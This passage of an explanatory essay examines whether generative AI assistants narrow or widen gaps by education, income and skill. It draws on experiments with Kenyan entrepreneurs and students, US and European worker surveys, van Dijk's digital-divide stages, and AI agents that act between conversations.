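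The agents also seem to have learned from the software. When it broke down, those who had been using it still solved problems faster than they had before they got it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest lasting gains among agents who had followed its suggestions most closely. In the Argentine experiment, by contrast, people who were quick to delegate remembered little. The difference may be that the agents had months of practice with similar problems and could see from each customer's reaction whether a reply had worked, while the Argentine participants saw one problem once and got no feedback.

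"Less skilled" in this study means lower past performance in the same job, not less education. Companies hire people they expect can do the work, which leaves out many of the most disadvantaged people. For this reason, Cruces and colleagues designed their experiment to run outside companies.

They also review other studies of particular jobs, where AI often narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers, but far from always. In one study of management consultants, AI improved the work of the weaker half by 43 percent and the work of the stronger half by 17 percent. But data on more than 160,000 software developers showed gains mainly among experienced ones, and in a university debating competition the stronger debaters gained more.

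### Kenyan entrepreneurs who got worse

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest counterexample in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They recruited 640 people who ran small businesses in Kenya, from poultry farms to internet cafés. They gave a random half free, unlimited use of a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. The others received standard business guides, which almost nobody seems to have used. They then surveyed everyone's revenue and profits four times over two months.

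On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. But compared with similar businesses without the assistant, revenue and profits fell by about 8 percent among businesses that had previously performed below the median and rose by about 15 percent among those that had performed above it. In the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the loss is nearly 10 percent and the gain is over 15 percent. The gain is less certain than the loss because a few very successful businesses make its estimate imprecise.

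Weaker prompting doesn't seem to explain this. The two groups asked similar numbers of questions, of similar length and on similar topics. When Otis and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict from the questions whether someone was a high or low performer, it was right 49 percent of the time, no better than chance. The advice the two groups received was just as hard to tell apart.

Low and high performers differed in the advice they acted on. The average user received about two dozen suggestions and had to choose among them. When low performers described recent changes to their business, 39 percent mentioned discounts or advertising without the assistant, and about 51 percent did with it. High performers more often described changes that suited their particular business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power during blackouts.

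Advice that sounds sensible can do damage. In an invented example, a shopkeeper buys an item for 80 shillings and sells 100 a week at 100 shillings each, for a weekly profit of 2,000 shillings. If she cuts the price by 10 percent, she earns only 10 shillings on each item and has to sell 200 a week to make the same profit. The discount may be a good idea for a shop with a large margin and a rival across the road, but she has to know whether her shop is like that.

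This explanation is less secure than the main result. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues attributed the result to the harder problems low performers brought to the assistant, but they replaced that explanation after further analysis. The current one relies on entrepreneurs' short descriptions of what they had changed. Money may matter as well as judgement, since a struggling business, unlike one with savings, can't afford the gaming accessories. Two months is also a short time for an advertising campaign to pay for itself.

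The groups don't closely match van Dijk's categories either. The researchers divided participants by revenue and profit, and the typical participant had a college degree. The trial shows that an assistant can widen the gap between more and less successful people, but it doesn't show that an assistant would widen the gap between education groups.

AI does not always favour people who already do well in business. The review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) cites a study by Cao and Bhatia in which AI encouraged people to start businesses, especially those without management experience or advanced business education. So an assistant could help more beginners start a business and still give the best advice to people who already run one well.

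### Students with the same chatbot

At work the finished email may be all that matters, but students are supposed to learn something. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave 318 university students a short course in either game theory or the programming language Python. Two-thirds of them could use GPT-4o while they studied, did an assignment and reviewed the material, but nobody could use it in the exam.

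The researchers read the chat logs from the assignment and sorted the students with access into five types. Some ignored the assistant and some copied its answers. Others tried the problem first, questioned the assistant's answer, or found and corrected its mistakes. Yi and colleagues call the first two types "limited engagement" and the other three "proactive and critical engagement". Just over half the game theory students and about three-fifths of the Python students showed limited engagement.

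Students who engaged actively did better in the exam, while those who copied did about as well as students without AI, or worse. Active engagement was more common among students from higher-ranked universities and those who had scored well on a quiz on the course's background knowledge. In game theory, moving up one tier out of three on either measure raised the chance of active engagement by 16 or 17 percentage points.

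To see how much of the better-prepared students' advantage came from their behaviour, Yi and colleagues calculated it twice. Let β be the extra exam points per tier, and β′ the extra points among students who engaged in the same way. The share of the advantage that behaviour accounts for is then

(β − β′) ÷ β

In the Python course, β for background knowledge was 2.753 and β′ was 1.881, so the share was 32 percent. The share for university ranking was 31 percent. In the game theory course, the shares were 19 percent for background knowledge and 14 percent for university ranking. Most of the advantage remained in both courses, so the paper's title is too strong.

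Even these shares may overstate the role of AI. They come only from students who had the assistant, and a student who tries a problem before asking a chatbot probably also tries it before asking a friend, which would have helped in the group without AI too. A better test is to use the random assignment to check whether well-prepared students had a larger advantage with AI than without it. They did in all four estimates, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and the Python course had only 54 students with AI and 27 without. The trial gives good reason to suspect that assistants widen gaps in learning, but it doesn't establish that they do.

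Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested whether students still knew more a week later. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, an American liberal arts college, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. Some worked in a room where they could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and the rest worked in a room where AI was forbidden.

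Students who could use AI got 63 percent of the test questions right, while those who couldn't got 56 percent right. A week later, when nobody had AI, the AI group was still 5 points ahead. Some of the initial gain came from cheating, which was more common in the AI room, but the researchers estimate that cheating explains at most about a third of it.

Students in the quarter with the lowest SAT scores gained the least. AI raised their test results by 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.40 in the second-highest quarter. The pattern by college grades was similar. Each quarter had only about 50 students, so these differences could be due to chance. Students in the bottom quarter at Middlebury are also still strong by national standards. Still, the result points in the same direction as the Python and game theory trial.

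How students used AI again seemed to matter. Of those who used it, 49 percent mostly had it explain things, and 32 percent mostly had it do the work. Students who had it do the work wrote better essays on the day, by 0.54 standard deviations, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than those of students who had never had AI. Students who asked for explanations wrote ordinary essays on the day and somewhat better ones a week later, though that gain is uncertain. Like the other trials, this one did not randomly assign how students used AI.

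Contractor and Reyes also compare their results with those of 13 other randomised experiments and find an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations, but the effects vary a lot. In one experiment, high-school students with an ordinary version of GPT-4 solved more practice problems and then did worse in an exam taken without it.

### Why one task levels and another doesn't

Some simple algebra shows when an assistant should narrow a gap. None of these researchers uses it, and it leaves out a lot. Let G be the gap between two people's results when they work alone. Let w be the share of the assisted result that comes from the assistant, and D the difference in value between the help that each person gets from it. With the assistant, the gap between their results is

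(1 − w) × G + w × D

This is smaller than G whenever D is smaller than G, so an assistant narrows a gap if people differ less in the help they get from it than in what they can do alone. If G is 0.5 and w is 0.75, the gap falls to about 0.13 when both people get equally good help (D is 0). It grows to about 0.58 when D is 0.6, even though both people have the same assistant.

In the Argentine experiment, D must have been small. The assistant had the report, which contained the answer, so someone who pasted the whole reply got most of the benefit. The support agents didn't have to ask the assistant for help. The Kenyan entrepreneurs had to pick a few suggestions out of many, and the right choice depended on information the assistant didn't have, such as their margins and their rivals. Some of them would have been better off without the assistant.

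Levelling therefore seems most likely when the assistant already has the facts, one good answer suits nearly everyone, and users can quickly tell if the answer has failed. This is an inference from a handful of studies that also differ in country, model and type of participant. A direct test would vary one feature at a time. For example, researchers could give half of a group of struggling shopkeepers an assistant that asks about costs and stock before recommending a discount, and the other half one that doesn't ask.

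The experiments used models from GPT-3 to GPT-4.1, and today's far more capable models could change the results. In the Python course, GPT-4o was already right so often that students had few mistakes to catch. On a self-contained task, a better model should raise w and shrink the gap further. On an open-ended task, it will help struggling users only if it also gets better at finding out what they haven't told it. Cruces and colleagues warn that their result is specific to one generation of AI and could weaken or reverse.

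Even if w rose to 1 and everyone handed in equally good work, G would stay the same. Two people can produce the same email with an assistant and still differ as much as before in what they can do alone. How much this matters depends on the purpose. If a better assistant had written Ben's appeal properly, he would have received the same money as Ana, and the council would not have tested him on housing law. But a student nurse who passes her coursework by having an assistant write it will struggle to answer a patient's question.

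If less-educated people get equally good results from an assistant without learning from it, their results will stay equal only while the assistant can do the whole task. The gap could open again when they lose access, when their allowance runs out, or when their job changes to checking the assistant's work. This isn't inevitable, since the support agents kept part of their gain when the software failed. But nobody has yet followed people with different levels of education long enough to see whether regular use of an assistant brings their unaided abilities closer together.

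## Who reports gains at work

In the experiments, researchers decided who had an assistant and what people used it for. In ordinary jobs, workers and employers decide, so people differ in whether they use AI and in what they gain from it. Surveys of workers can measure both differences, though they rely mostly on self-reports.

### The Northeastern University survey

Between June and August 2026, researchers at Northeastern University surveyed 38,375 American adults, 20,275 of whom were working. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45 percent of the workers used AI for their work at least once a month. Another 10 percent had tried it only once or twice, and the researchers did not count them as users. Thirty-three percent of all workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them at least an hour a week.

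Eight percent of workers accounted for half of all the hours saved. This is partly because most workers saved little or nothing. If the 33 percent who saved time had all saved the same amount, 16.5 percent of workers would still have accounted for half of the hours. The actual figure is about half of that, so savings are also very unequal among the workers who saved time.

Lazer and colleagues also valued each saved hour by the worker's household income. By this measure, the top 10 percent of workers received 68 percent of the total value. That figure needs some care, because household income includes a partner's earnings, and a saved hour only becomes income if someone pays for it.

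| Share who save an hour a week or more | Higher group | Lower group | Ratio | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graduate degree, and high school graduates | 59% | 20% | 3.0 | 39 points |
| Household income of $100,000 or more, and under $50,000 | 54% | 19% | 2.8 | 35 points |
| Aged 25 to 44, and 18 to 24 | 39% | 25% | 1.6 | 14 points |
| Men, and women | 38% | 27% | 1.4 | 11 points |
| Information and technology, and hospitality or service | 74% | 20% | 3.7 | 54 points |

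Education and income are the personal characteristics that matter most, as van Dijk would expect. The gender gap is smaller and may arise partly because men use chatbots much more often. Although young adults are the keenest users of chatbots in general, workers under 25 were slightly less likely to save time at work than those aged 45 to 64 (28 percent). Many young people work in shops and restaurants, where AI assistants have fewer uses.

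Time savings also rose steeply with seniority. The American polling company Gallup similarly finds that workers report better productivity, particularly in leadership and knowledge-based roles. Junior workers in the Northeastern survey were also more worried. Twenty-two percent of those with limited experience who usually follow instructions expected AI to have only a negative effect on their job over the next five years, compared with 9 percent of those who set their organisation's strategy.

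### How far to trust the figures

The Northeastern researchers recruited people through an online survey marketplace rather than drawing a random sample. They set quotas for age, gender and race in each state, and weighted the answers to match the population on those characteristics as well as education and type of area. If high school graduates who answer online surveys use AI more than other high school graduates do, the survey will overstate use in that group, and weighting can't correct this.

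Other surveys offer a rough check. The Federal Reserve's *Employment and Job Quality* covers 2025. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) and Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, which uses Gallup data, cover the first half of 2026.

| Survey | When | What counts as using AI at work | Share of workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Reserve | 2025 | Used generative AI in the previous month | 25% |
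| U.S. Census Bureau | March 2026 | Used AI for any of 11 tasks | 55% |
| Kemp | April to June 2026 | Uses AI in their role | 52% |
| Lazer and colleagues | June to August 2026 | Uses AI at least monthly | 45% |

The Census question gave voice recognition and machine learning as examples of AI, which probably raises its figure. The Federal Reserve asked earlier and told people to ignore AI results in search engines. Compared with these figures, Northeastern's 45 percent looks plausible. The Federal Reserve also found that 43 percent of workers with a graduate degree used AI, compared with 10 percent of those with a high school education or less. That ratio of 4.3 is larger than the 2.5 in the Northeastern survey, so the direction of the education gap is much more certain than its size.

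Time saved is harder to check, because people have to imagine how long a week's work would have taken without AI. They may forget the half hour they spent correcting a draft that appeared in ten seconds. In the Census survey, 61 percent of those who had used AI at work in the past week said it saved them an hour or more. Since only 70 percent of AI users had used it that week, this works out to about 23 percent of all workers, well below Northeastern's 33 percent. The two surveys asked different questions, but the ten-point difference shows that such estimates are imprecise.

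Measuring time saved in hours also favours people who work long hours. A part-time cleaner who saves 45 minutes in a ten-hour week doesn't count as saving time in the Northeastern figures, while a lawyer who saves one hour out of 50 does.

### How much of the education gap comes from use

A worker can miss out on saving time by not using AI, or by using it without much success. The share of a group that saves time is therefore

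share who use AI × share of users who save time

Among workers with a graduate degree, 74 percent use AI and 59 percent save time with it, so about 80 percent of users save time. Among high school graduates, 30 percent use it and 20 percent save time, so about 67 percent of users do. The table adds two hypothetical groups of high school graduates, each matching workers with a graduate degree in one respect.

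| Group | Use AI | Users who save time | All who save time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High school graduates | 30% | 67% | 20% |
| The same, with the graduate-degree rate of use | 74% | 67% | 49% |
| The same, with the graduate-degree success rate | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Workers with a graduate degree | 74% | 80% | 59% |

If high school graduates used AI as often as workers with a graduate degree but kept their own success rate, 49 percent would save time. That would close 29 of the 39 points, leaving 10 due to the difference in success. Raising their success rate first would close only 4 points, leaving 35 due to the difference in use. About 6 points appear only when both rates rise, so they count toward whichever rate changes second. The difference in use therefore accounts for about three-quarters to nine-tenths of the gap.

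This calculation doesn't predict what would happen if more high school graduates started using AI, because those who use it now probably have jobs in which it helps. A warehouse worker whose company tells everyone to use an assistant will have fewer tasks for it than a bookkeeper who chose to use one, and is less likely to save an hour. If so, the result of equal use would be below 49 percent, perhaps far below.

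Workers' jobs only partly explain whether they use AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed American workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, then asked which ones they did and which they used AI for. Within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers used AI. Published scores of how well AI suits each occupation predicted 5 to 53 percent of the variation in use across occupations, depending on the score.

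Clerical workers used AI less than the scores suggested. Bick and colleagues think modest technical skills and privacy rules may hold them back. Workers in jobs with a lot of autonomy used it more than expected. Similarly, in the Federal Reserve's figures, 30 percent of employees who usually control how they complete their tasks used AI, compared with 20 percent of those with less control. Among workers with a graduate degree, 31 percent said their employer encouraged them to use AI, compared with 8 percent of those with a high school education or less.

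So the "use" part of the gap combines nearly all of van Dijk's barriers. A high school graduate may not use AI at work because the employer hasn't provided it, nobody has explained it, it doesn't appeal to them, or the job gives them no occasion to use it. The decomposition can't separate these reasons, and each would need a different remedy.

The gap in success may also be partly due to how often people use AI. Someone who opens an assistant once a month counts as a user but will rarely save an hour every week. In the Census survey, 75 percent of AI users with at least a bachelor's degree had used it in the past week, compared with 59 percent of those with a high school education or less, making the second group about 79 percent as likely to have used it that week. In the Northeastern survey, users with a high school education were about 84 percent as likely to save time as those with a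 graduate degree. Frequency alone could therefore account for the gap in success, though the education groups differ slightly between the surveys.

People who use AI more often report saving more time. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, 33.5 percent of daily users in November 2024 saved at least four hours a week, compared with 11.5 percent of those who used it on one day of the week. But people also use a tool more often when it suits their work. Epoch AI found that workers saved time on 37 percent of the tasks in which AI did part of the work, and on 53 percent of those in which it did most or all. A person whose job is mainly tasks that AI can finish has reason to use it daily and will save more time each day.

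### Training from an employer

About a third of the AI users in the Northeastern survey had received formal training from their employer. Of these, 83 percent saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67 percent of users without it. The difference is encouraging, especially since so many Danish workers said they needed training.

Selection may explain part of the association between training and saving time. A company is more likely to train the staff whose work AI suits, and a company that pays for courses may also pay for better models. Suppose that training has no effect, and that 90 percent of users in suitable jobs save time compared with 50 percent of users in other jobs. If 82 percent of trained users and 43 percent of untrained users had suitable jobs, the survey would show the same 83 and 67 percent. That would be a big difference between the two groups' jobs, so selection probably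 doesn't explain the whole association, but it could easily explain a good part of it.

Other research on employers has the same difficulty. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) notes that time savings in Denmark varied considerably with how much employers encouraged AI use and invested in accompanying changes. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* finds larger reported gains where managers actively support AI and it fits well into existing systems. The managers' support might cause those gains, or supportive managers might run departments where AI works well anyway.

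Even if training caused the full difference, training only the people who already use AI would do little to narrow the education gap. Raising the success rate of high school graduates from 67 to 83 percent would raise the share of them who save time from 20 to about 25 percent, still 34 points behind workers with a graduate degree. Training would have to bring in new users to narrow the gap much further.

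### AI users already have better jobs

Gallup runs the American Job Quality Study with the non-profits Jobs for the Future and The Families and Workers Fund. In early 2026 the study surveyed 17,874 workers aged 18 to 75, as Peck (2026) reports in *A majority of Americans have low-quality jobs*. It defines a "quality job" as one that meets minimum standards across five areas: pay and benefits, safety and respect, opportunities to develop, a say in decisions, and control over schedules and workload. Only 41 percent of workers had one.

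Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026) found that 52 percent of employees who used AI at least weekly had quality jobs, compared with 32 percent of those who never used it. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, interprets this to mean that the benefits of AI, such as faster work and more creativity, go mainly to people who already had good jobs. This explanation seems more likely than AI having made the jobs good. The definition of a quality job includes influence over decisions about the job, such as how the employer introduces technology, and people with that influence can choose tools that help them.

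The study's other figures support this reading. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reports that 28 percent of employees used AI at least weekly and 54 percent had not used it at work, which leaves 18 percent who used it less than weekly. For 41 percent of all employees to have quality jobs, about half of these occasional users must have had one, nearly the same share as among weekly users. If AI made jobs better, weekly users should be much more likely than occasional users to have quality jobs. This calculation is rough because it assumes that all these figures describe the same workers, and rounding could move the result by several points.

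The overall share of quality jobs was also 41 percent in 2025. AI use at work grew over that year without any visible change in job quality, though one year is short and other changes in the labour market may have hidden an effect. More than 11,000 people answered in both years, so the researchers could run a better test by checking whether jobs improved more for people who started using AI in between than for others.

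The study shows that people with good jobs use AI more. It doesn't yet show van Dijk's feedback loop, which would also require AI to bring them better jobs. Workers with more education are more likely to expect that it will. In the Federal Reserve's survey, 29 percent of workers with a graduate degree thought AI would improve their career, compared with 12 percent of those with a high school education or less. The two groups were about equally likely to worry that AI would replace their job (20 and 17 percent).

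### Who keeps the saved hour

Survey figures on time saved don't show what workers and employers do as a result. A worker who finishes a report an hour early can rest, go home or do more work. The employer can pay the worker more, ask for a second report or hire fewer people.

Some employers do seem to ask for more. In the Northeastern survey, 66 percent of workers at places where almost everyone uses AI said their employer had expected more of them since AI became available, compared with 25 percent at places where only a few people use it. Companies in competitive industries may be quicker to adopt AI and more demanding anyway, so AI may not have caused the whole difference.

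Humlum and Vestergaard's later research in Denmark linked the answers of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations to official records of pay and hours, so it doesn't depend only on what workers say (Fortune, 2025). AI users reported saving about 3 percent of their time, but the records showed no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations. More than 80 percent of workers used the saved time for more work, and fewer than 10 percent took it as time off, according to Futurism. These results are for older models, and pay may respond slowly, since many employers review it only once a year.

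South Korean workers seem to have kept more of the benefit. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) used a representative survey and found that AI reduced working time by 3.8 percent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Workers who saved more time did not produce noticeably more, and mostly spent the saved time on leisure during working hours. This benefit appears in neither pay nor output. It is also easier to get in jobs where nobody counts calls or parcels, which gives better-placed workers another advantage.

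Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that 51 percent of American workers expect AI at work to benefit only or mostly business owners and executives, while 6 percent expect most or all of the benefit to go to workers. Groundwork Collaborative is an advocacy group, though the polling company Ipsos ran the survey. The survey measured expectations, and most workers cannot see where their company's gains go.

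Andrew Leigh, an Australian economist and politician, gives a reason why they might be right. In *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, Leigh (2026) accepts that AI may narrow pay differences by helping less experienced workers catch up. But when AI takes over a task, part of the income from it moves from workers to the owners of the technology or the business. He cites a model by the economist Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth, households that already own a lot gain most, and their higher returns compound.

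Pay can become more equal among workers even as their share of a company's income falls. In an invented example, a company without AI pays a junior accountant $40,000 and a senior one $60,000, and the owner makes $50,000. With AI, the junior's pay rises to $48,000, the senior's stays the same, and the owner makes $92,000. The senior now earns 1.25 times as much as the junior instead of 1.5 times, but the accountants' share of the company's income has fallen from 67 to 54 percent.

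Leigh also worries that a few AI companies could charge the rest of the economy a kind of toll. Whether they can depends on how much they compete with each other. If older models keep getting cheaper, a company that doesn't need the newest one could avoid most of the toll. The gains might then go to the businesses that use AI, or to their customers through lower prices. The shift from labour to capital could happen either way, since the owner in the example gains even if AI costs almost nothing.

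Helping new workers catch up with experienced ones doesn't protect their jobs. Most of the customer support agents whom AI helped in the earlier study worked in the Philippines. Leigh names that country and India as places whose service exports AI could threaten. A new agent in the Philippines might catch up with experienced colleagues and later lose the work because the client needs fewer agents.

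### Why experiments can show levelling

These findings are consistent with the Argentine experiment by Cruces and colleagues, in which the same assistant closed about three-quarters of the gap between education groups. They gave everyone with access a task that AI could help with, and most people in both groups used the assistant, which removed nearly all of the difference in use. In the Northeastern survey, difference in use accounts for at least three-quarters of the education gap. The rest comes from a much smaller difference in success among users.

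Another difference is that the experiment scored the quality of people's work, while the survey recorded how much time they said they saved. A less-educated worker who used AI to write a much better letter in the same amount of time would raise the average score in the experiment but show no gain in the survey.

AI can narrow the gap between education groups among its users while widening it across the workforce. In the experiment, access to the assistant raised the lower-education group's scores by 1.24 standard deviations and the higher-education group's by 0.83. Suppose that workers gained this much if they used AI and nothing if they didn't, and that 30 percent of the first group and 74 percent of the second used it, as in the Northeastern survey. The average gain would be 0.37 standard deviations in the lower-education group and 0.61 in the higher, so the gap between them would grow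 from 0.55 to 0.79.

Under these assumptions, the gap shrinks only if the lower-education group's rate of use is at least two-thirds of the higher-education group's. In the survey it is about two-fifths. The exact threshold means little, because the example mixes two countries and two ways of dividing people by education. The example probably also overstates how much AI could help the lower-education group, because it assumes that everyone's job contains problems like the one in the experiment. With an AI assistant's help, a hotel cleaner may be as able as a manager to diagnose a cafeteria's problems, but that work isn't part of the cleaner's job.

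## Do the barriers come in this order for AI?

Van Dijk's sequence makes three claims, and evidence against one of them need not count against the others.

| Claim | What it means for AI assistants | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessity | Nobody reaches a later stage without passing the earlier ones | Many people who use or benefit from AI without wanting it or knowing how to work with it |
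| Shift | As assistants spread, the main gaps move from motivation and material access to skills and usage | Gaps at every stage that open and close together, or an early gap that keeps reopening |
| Persistence | Gaps in skills and usage last longest | A usage gap that closes while the material gap remains |

In *The Evolution of the Digital Divide*, van Dijk claims that the internet's divide shifted from the early kinds of access to the later ones within about ten years. ChatGPT is only four years old, and about half of Americans and Spaniards use generative AI. That level of use is between van Dijk's two tipping points, where he expects gaps in access to still be wide, so an unfinished shift for AI doesn't refute his model.

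The American figures on men and women fit the shift quite well. The gap in chatbot use fell from 11 percentage points in 2024 to 3 in 2026, when the gap in daily use was 7. But the levels also overlap. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* notes that rich countries still have the highest rates of AI use, while users already differ in how they use it.

After four years, it is hard to test whether a gap will last. One way to compare gaps is by their half-life, the time each takes to halve. If the gender gap in using AI at all shrank at a steady rate, its half-life was about 13 months, though Pew's new wording may explain part of the fall. Calculating a half-life for the gender gap in daily use would require Pew to measure daily use again.

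### The Croatian survey

Čavar, Brezovec and Dubreta (2026), in *Who Did AI Leave Behind?*, applied Christoph Lutz's shorter sequence to a nationally representative sample of 500 Croatians. Its three levels are access, skills and outcomes. In this sequence, limited access holds back skills, and limited access and limited skills both reduce the benefits. Respondents rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and reported how often they used AI tools.

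| Average agreement, by use of AI | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I can afford about €25 a month for AI tools | 2.00 | 2.40 | 2.37 | 2.61 |
| I know enough about AI tools | 1.98 | 2.41 | 2.92 | 3.37 |
| I would struggle to master them without help | 3.25 | 2.91 | 2.70 | 2.11 |
| They are not useful to me | 3.56 | 3.11 | 2.65 | 2.10 |

People who use AI often gave the most favourable answers to all four statements, and people who never use it gave the least favourable. Čavar and colleagues conclude that their findings fully support Lutz's sequence, but acknowledge that a one-time survey can't show what causes what.

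In Lutz's sequence, being able to get a tool comes before using it, but the researchers' regressions reverse this order by using frequency of use to predict whether people thought they could afford a subscription. Frequency of use explained only 1.9 percent of the variation in answers. Frequent users may think €25 is worth paying, or people with more money may use AI more.

The statement about usefulness has a similar problem. Čavar and colleagues treat it as a measure of outcomes, their last level, but van Dijk would count the same belief as motivation, his first stage. The link between use and usefulness is therefore equally consistent with use bringing benefits and with people starting to use AI because they expect benefits.

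The survey allows one rough test of necessity. Frequent users gave the affordability statement an average of 2.61, so at least 19 percent of them must have disagreed. (If everyone who disagreed chose 1 and everyone else chose 3, that average would require 19.5 percent to disagree.) Some frequent users therefore can't afford a subscription and presumably use free plans. A free account is also material access, so this doesn't refute van Dijk, but it makes the affordability of a paid plan a poor measure of his second stage.

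Čavar and colleagues also argue that how often people use AI now matters more than their age or gender. Once they accounted for frequency of use, age no longer predicted whether people found AI useful. But if older people find AI less useful because they use it less, age still matters, and holding use constant hides its effect. The survey also had no data on education, income or occupation, so it can't show that education and occupation, which van Dijk considers among the most important categories, have lost their influence.

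### Students in 58 countries

*Who gets to use ChatGPT?* (2026) analyses survey answers from 20,242 university students in 58 countries. Students were more likely to use ChatGPT in countries that scored higher on the ICT Development Index, a measure of national digital development. The country where they studied predicted their use better than their citizenship did, which suggests that local conditions affect use.

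"Functional access" best explained the link between a country's development and its students' use of ChatGPT. In the study's framework, it connects national infrastructure, university and local-language support, and students' own characteristics. As van Dijk would expect, good infrastructure alone did not ensure widespread use.

The study's methods can't establish an order, however. Its logistic regression estimates how the odds of using ChatGPT vary with students' characteristics, and its cluster analysis sorts students into three groups, but neither shows what came first. The study also uses a form of path modelling but, as with the Dutch survey of skills and uses, the same data can also fit a model with the direction of influence reversed.

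Opposite causal orders can produce the same correlations. Suppose access and skill have a correlation of 0.5, and skill and use have a correlation of 0.6. If access leads to skill and skill leads to use, with no other links, access and use should have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The correlation should also be 0.3 if use leads to skill and skill leads to better access.

The answers probably come from the early 2024 survey described in *Higher education students' perceptions of ChatGPT* (2025). A survey from one period can't show a gap moving from one stage to another. This survey also covered only university students, so it can't show much about education gaps.

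*Generative AI and knowledge management in higher education*, a related analysis of 11,910 students, found that those in less developed countries viewed ChatGPT's effects slightly more positively. This fits the idea that access rather than motivation is the main obstacle for students in those countries. However, the correlation was weak, and students who manage to use ChatGPT there may be unusually motivated.

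### When use comes first

Van Dijk accepts that people learn most digital skills through practice, but there is still little direct evidence of how this works with AI. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) asked university students to recall how their skills had developed, so its results depend on memory. It cites research that observed people repeatedly, including a year-long study of one graduate student and a semester-long study of 11 students.

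Motivation can also change after people start using AI. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their average motivation rose from 2.13 to 2.36 on a four-point scale, then fell back to 2.17. Their positive and negative attitudes to AI both weakened, yet they rated themselves as more dependent on it. The group was small, but the results suggest that people can keep using AI out of habit or need after their enthusiasm fades.

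Internet users, too, could evidently pass a stage of access and later return to it. Van Dijk cites a 2002 survey in which between 27 and 44 percent of American internet users said they had gone offline for long periods. Another 10 percent of the population had given up their connection.

If use builds skill, the claim of necessity weakens, but the claim of persistence may strengthen. Suppose two groups start 10 points apart in both skill and use. Each month, the skill gap shrinks by 20 percent, and the new use gap equals half the old use gap plus three-tenths of the old skill gap. After five months, both gaps are about 3.3 points.

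Now suppose that practice also builds skill, so that three-tenths of the gap in use is added to the gap in skill each month. After five months, the gap in use is still 6.7 points and the gap in skill has grown slightly, to 10.9. These numbers are invented, and the effect would be weaker if beginners learned more from each hour of practice than experienced users did. But a loop like this, which breaks van Dijk's order, could also make the later gaps last longer.

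Some people use AI without choosing to. Search engines show AI answers above their results, office programs offer to write emails, and employers build AI into the systems their staff must use. The theory had the same problem with computers, which van Dijk noted in 2017 were obligatory in schools and workplaces.

Van Dijk could reasonably reply that someone who reads an AI answer in a search engine hasn't appropriated the technology. But if only chosen use counts, motivation comes before use by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise. An employee who has to use an assistant every day is a harder case for Van Dijk, because that person may become a frequent and skilled user while still disliking the assistant. Motivation isn't necessary for use in that case, though a reluctant user may find fewer new purposes for the assistant.

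Assistants can also teach people how to use them. Anyone can ask ChatGPT how to word a request, and in October 2026 OpenAI began testing a feature in Codex that suggests the user's next message, which the user can accept with one key and edit before sending. Only adults with a Pro plan can use the test version. In May, Plus and Pro subscribers were also the first to get more personalised replies, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

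Features like these mean users have to explain less. When subscribers get them first, people on the free plan need more skill to get the same result. In van Dijk's sequence, material access gives people the chance to learn, but here better access also reduces what they have to learn. Users still need some skill. Ben could have asked the assistant what to include in his benefit appeal, but he didn't know anything was missing.

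### Agents that work between conversations

OpenAI's dots need even less instruction. Each dot has its own cloud computer. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps and suggest or complete the next steps in a project. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot investigates why a household bill has risen and looks for a cheaper alternative (Lacsina, *From finding deals to tracking bills*).

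To do this with an ordinary chatbot, a person has to notice the higher bill, think of asking about it and provide the figures. With a dot, the person sets a goal, connects the necessary apps and decides what the dot may do on its own. The dot therefore lowers the skills barrier, and perhaps the usage barrier even more. Van Dijk's skilled owners who rarely used their computers often lacked time or occasion, but a dot can check the bills every month without a reminder.

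People have delegated digital work before. Van Dijk mentioned older managers who avoided the internet and told their secretaries to use email for them. These managers could benefit from email without learning to use it, and an agent offers something similar to people who have no secretary.

Delegating well is a skill, and it resembles van Dijk's strategic skill more than his operational skill. The user has to choose a sensible goal, set limits and judge the result. For example, they have to notice if a cheaper phone contract has a large exit fee or poor coverage in their village. OpenAI lets users review a dot's work and stop a job, and a dot requests approval before sensitive actions, but these safeguards help only people who understand what they are approving.

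An agent may also increase the number of mistakes to catch. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 20 answers a month from a chatbot, and 5 percent are wrong. If Ana catches 80 percent of the mistakes and Ben catches 30 percent, as before, she misses 0.2 a month and he misses 0.7. Each then gets an agent that takes 200 steps a month, and 1 percent are wrong. Ana now misses 0.4 mistakes a month and Ben misses 1.4, so the difference between them doubles even though the agent makes a fifth as many mistakes per step as the chatbot made per answer.

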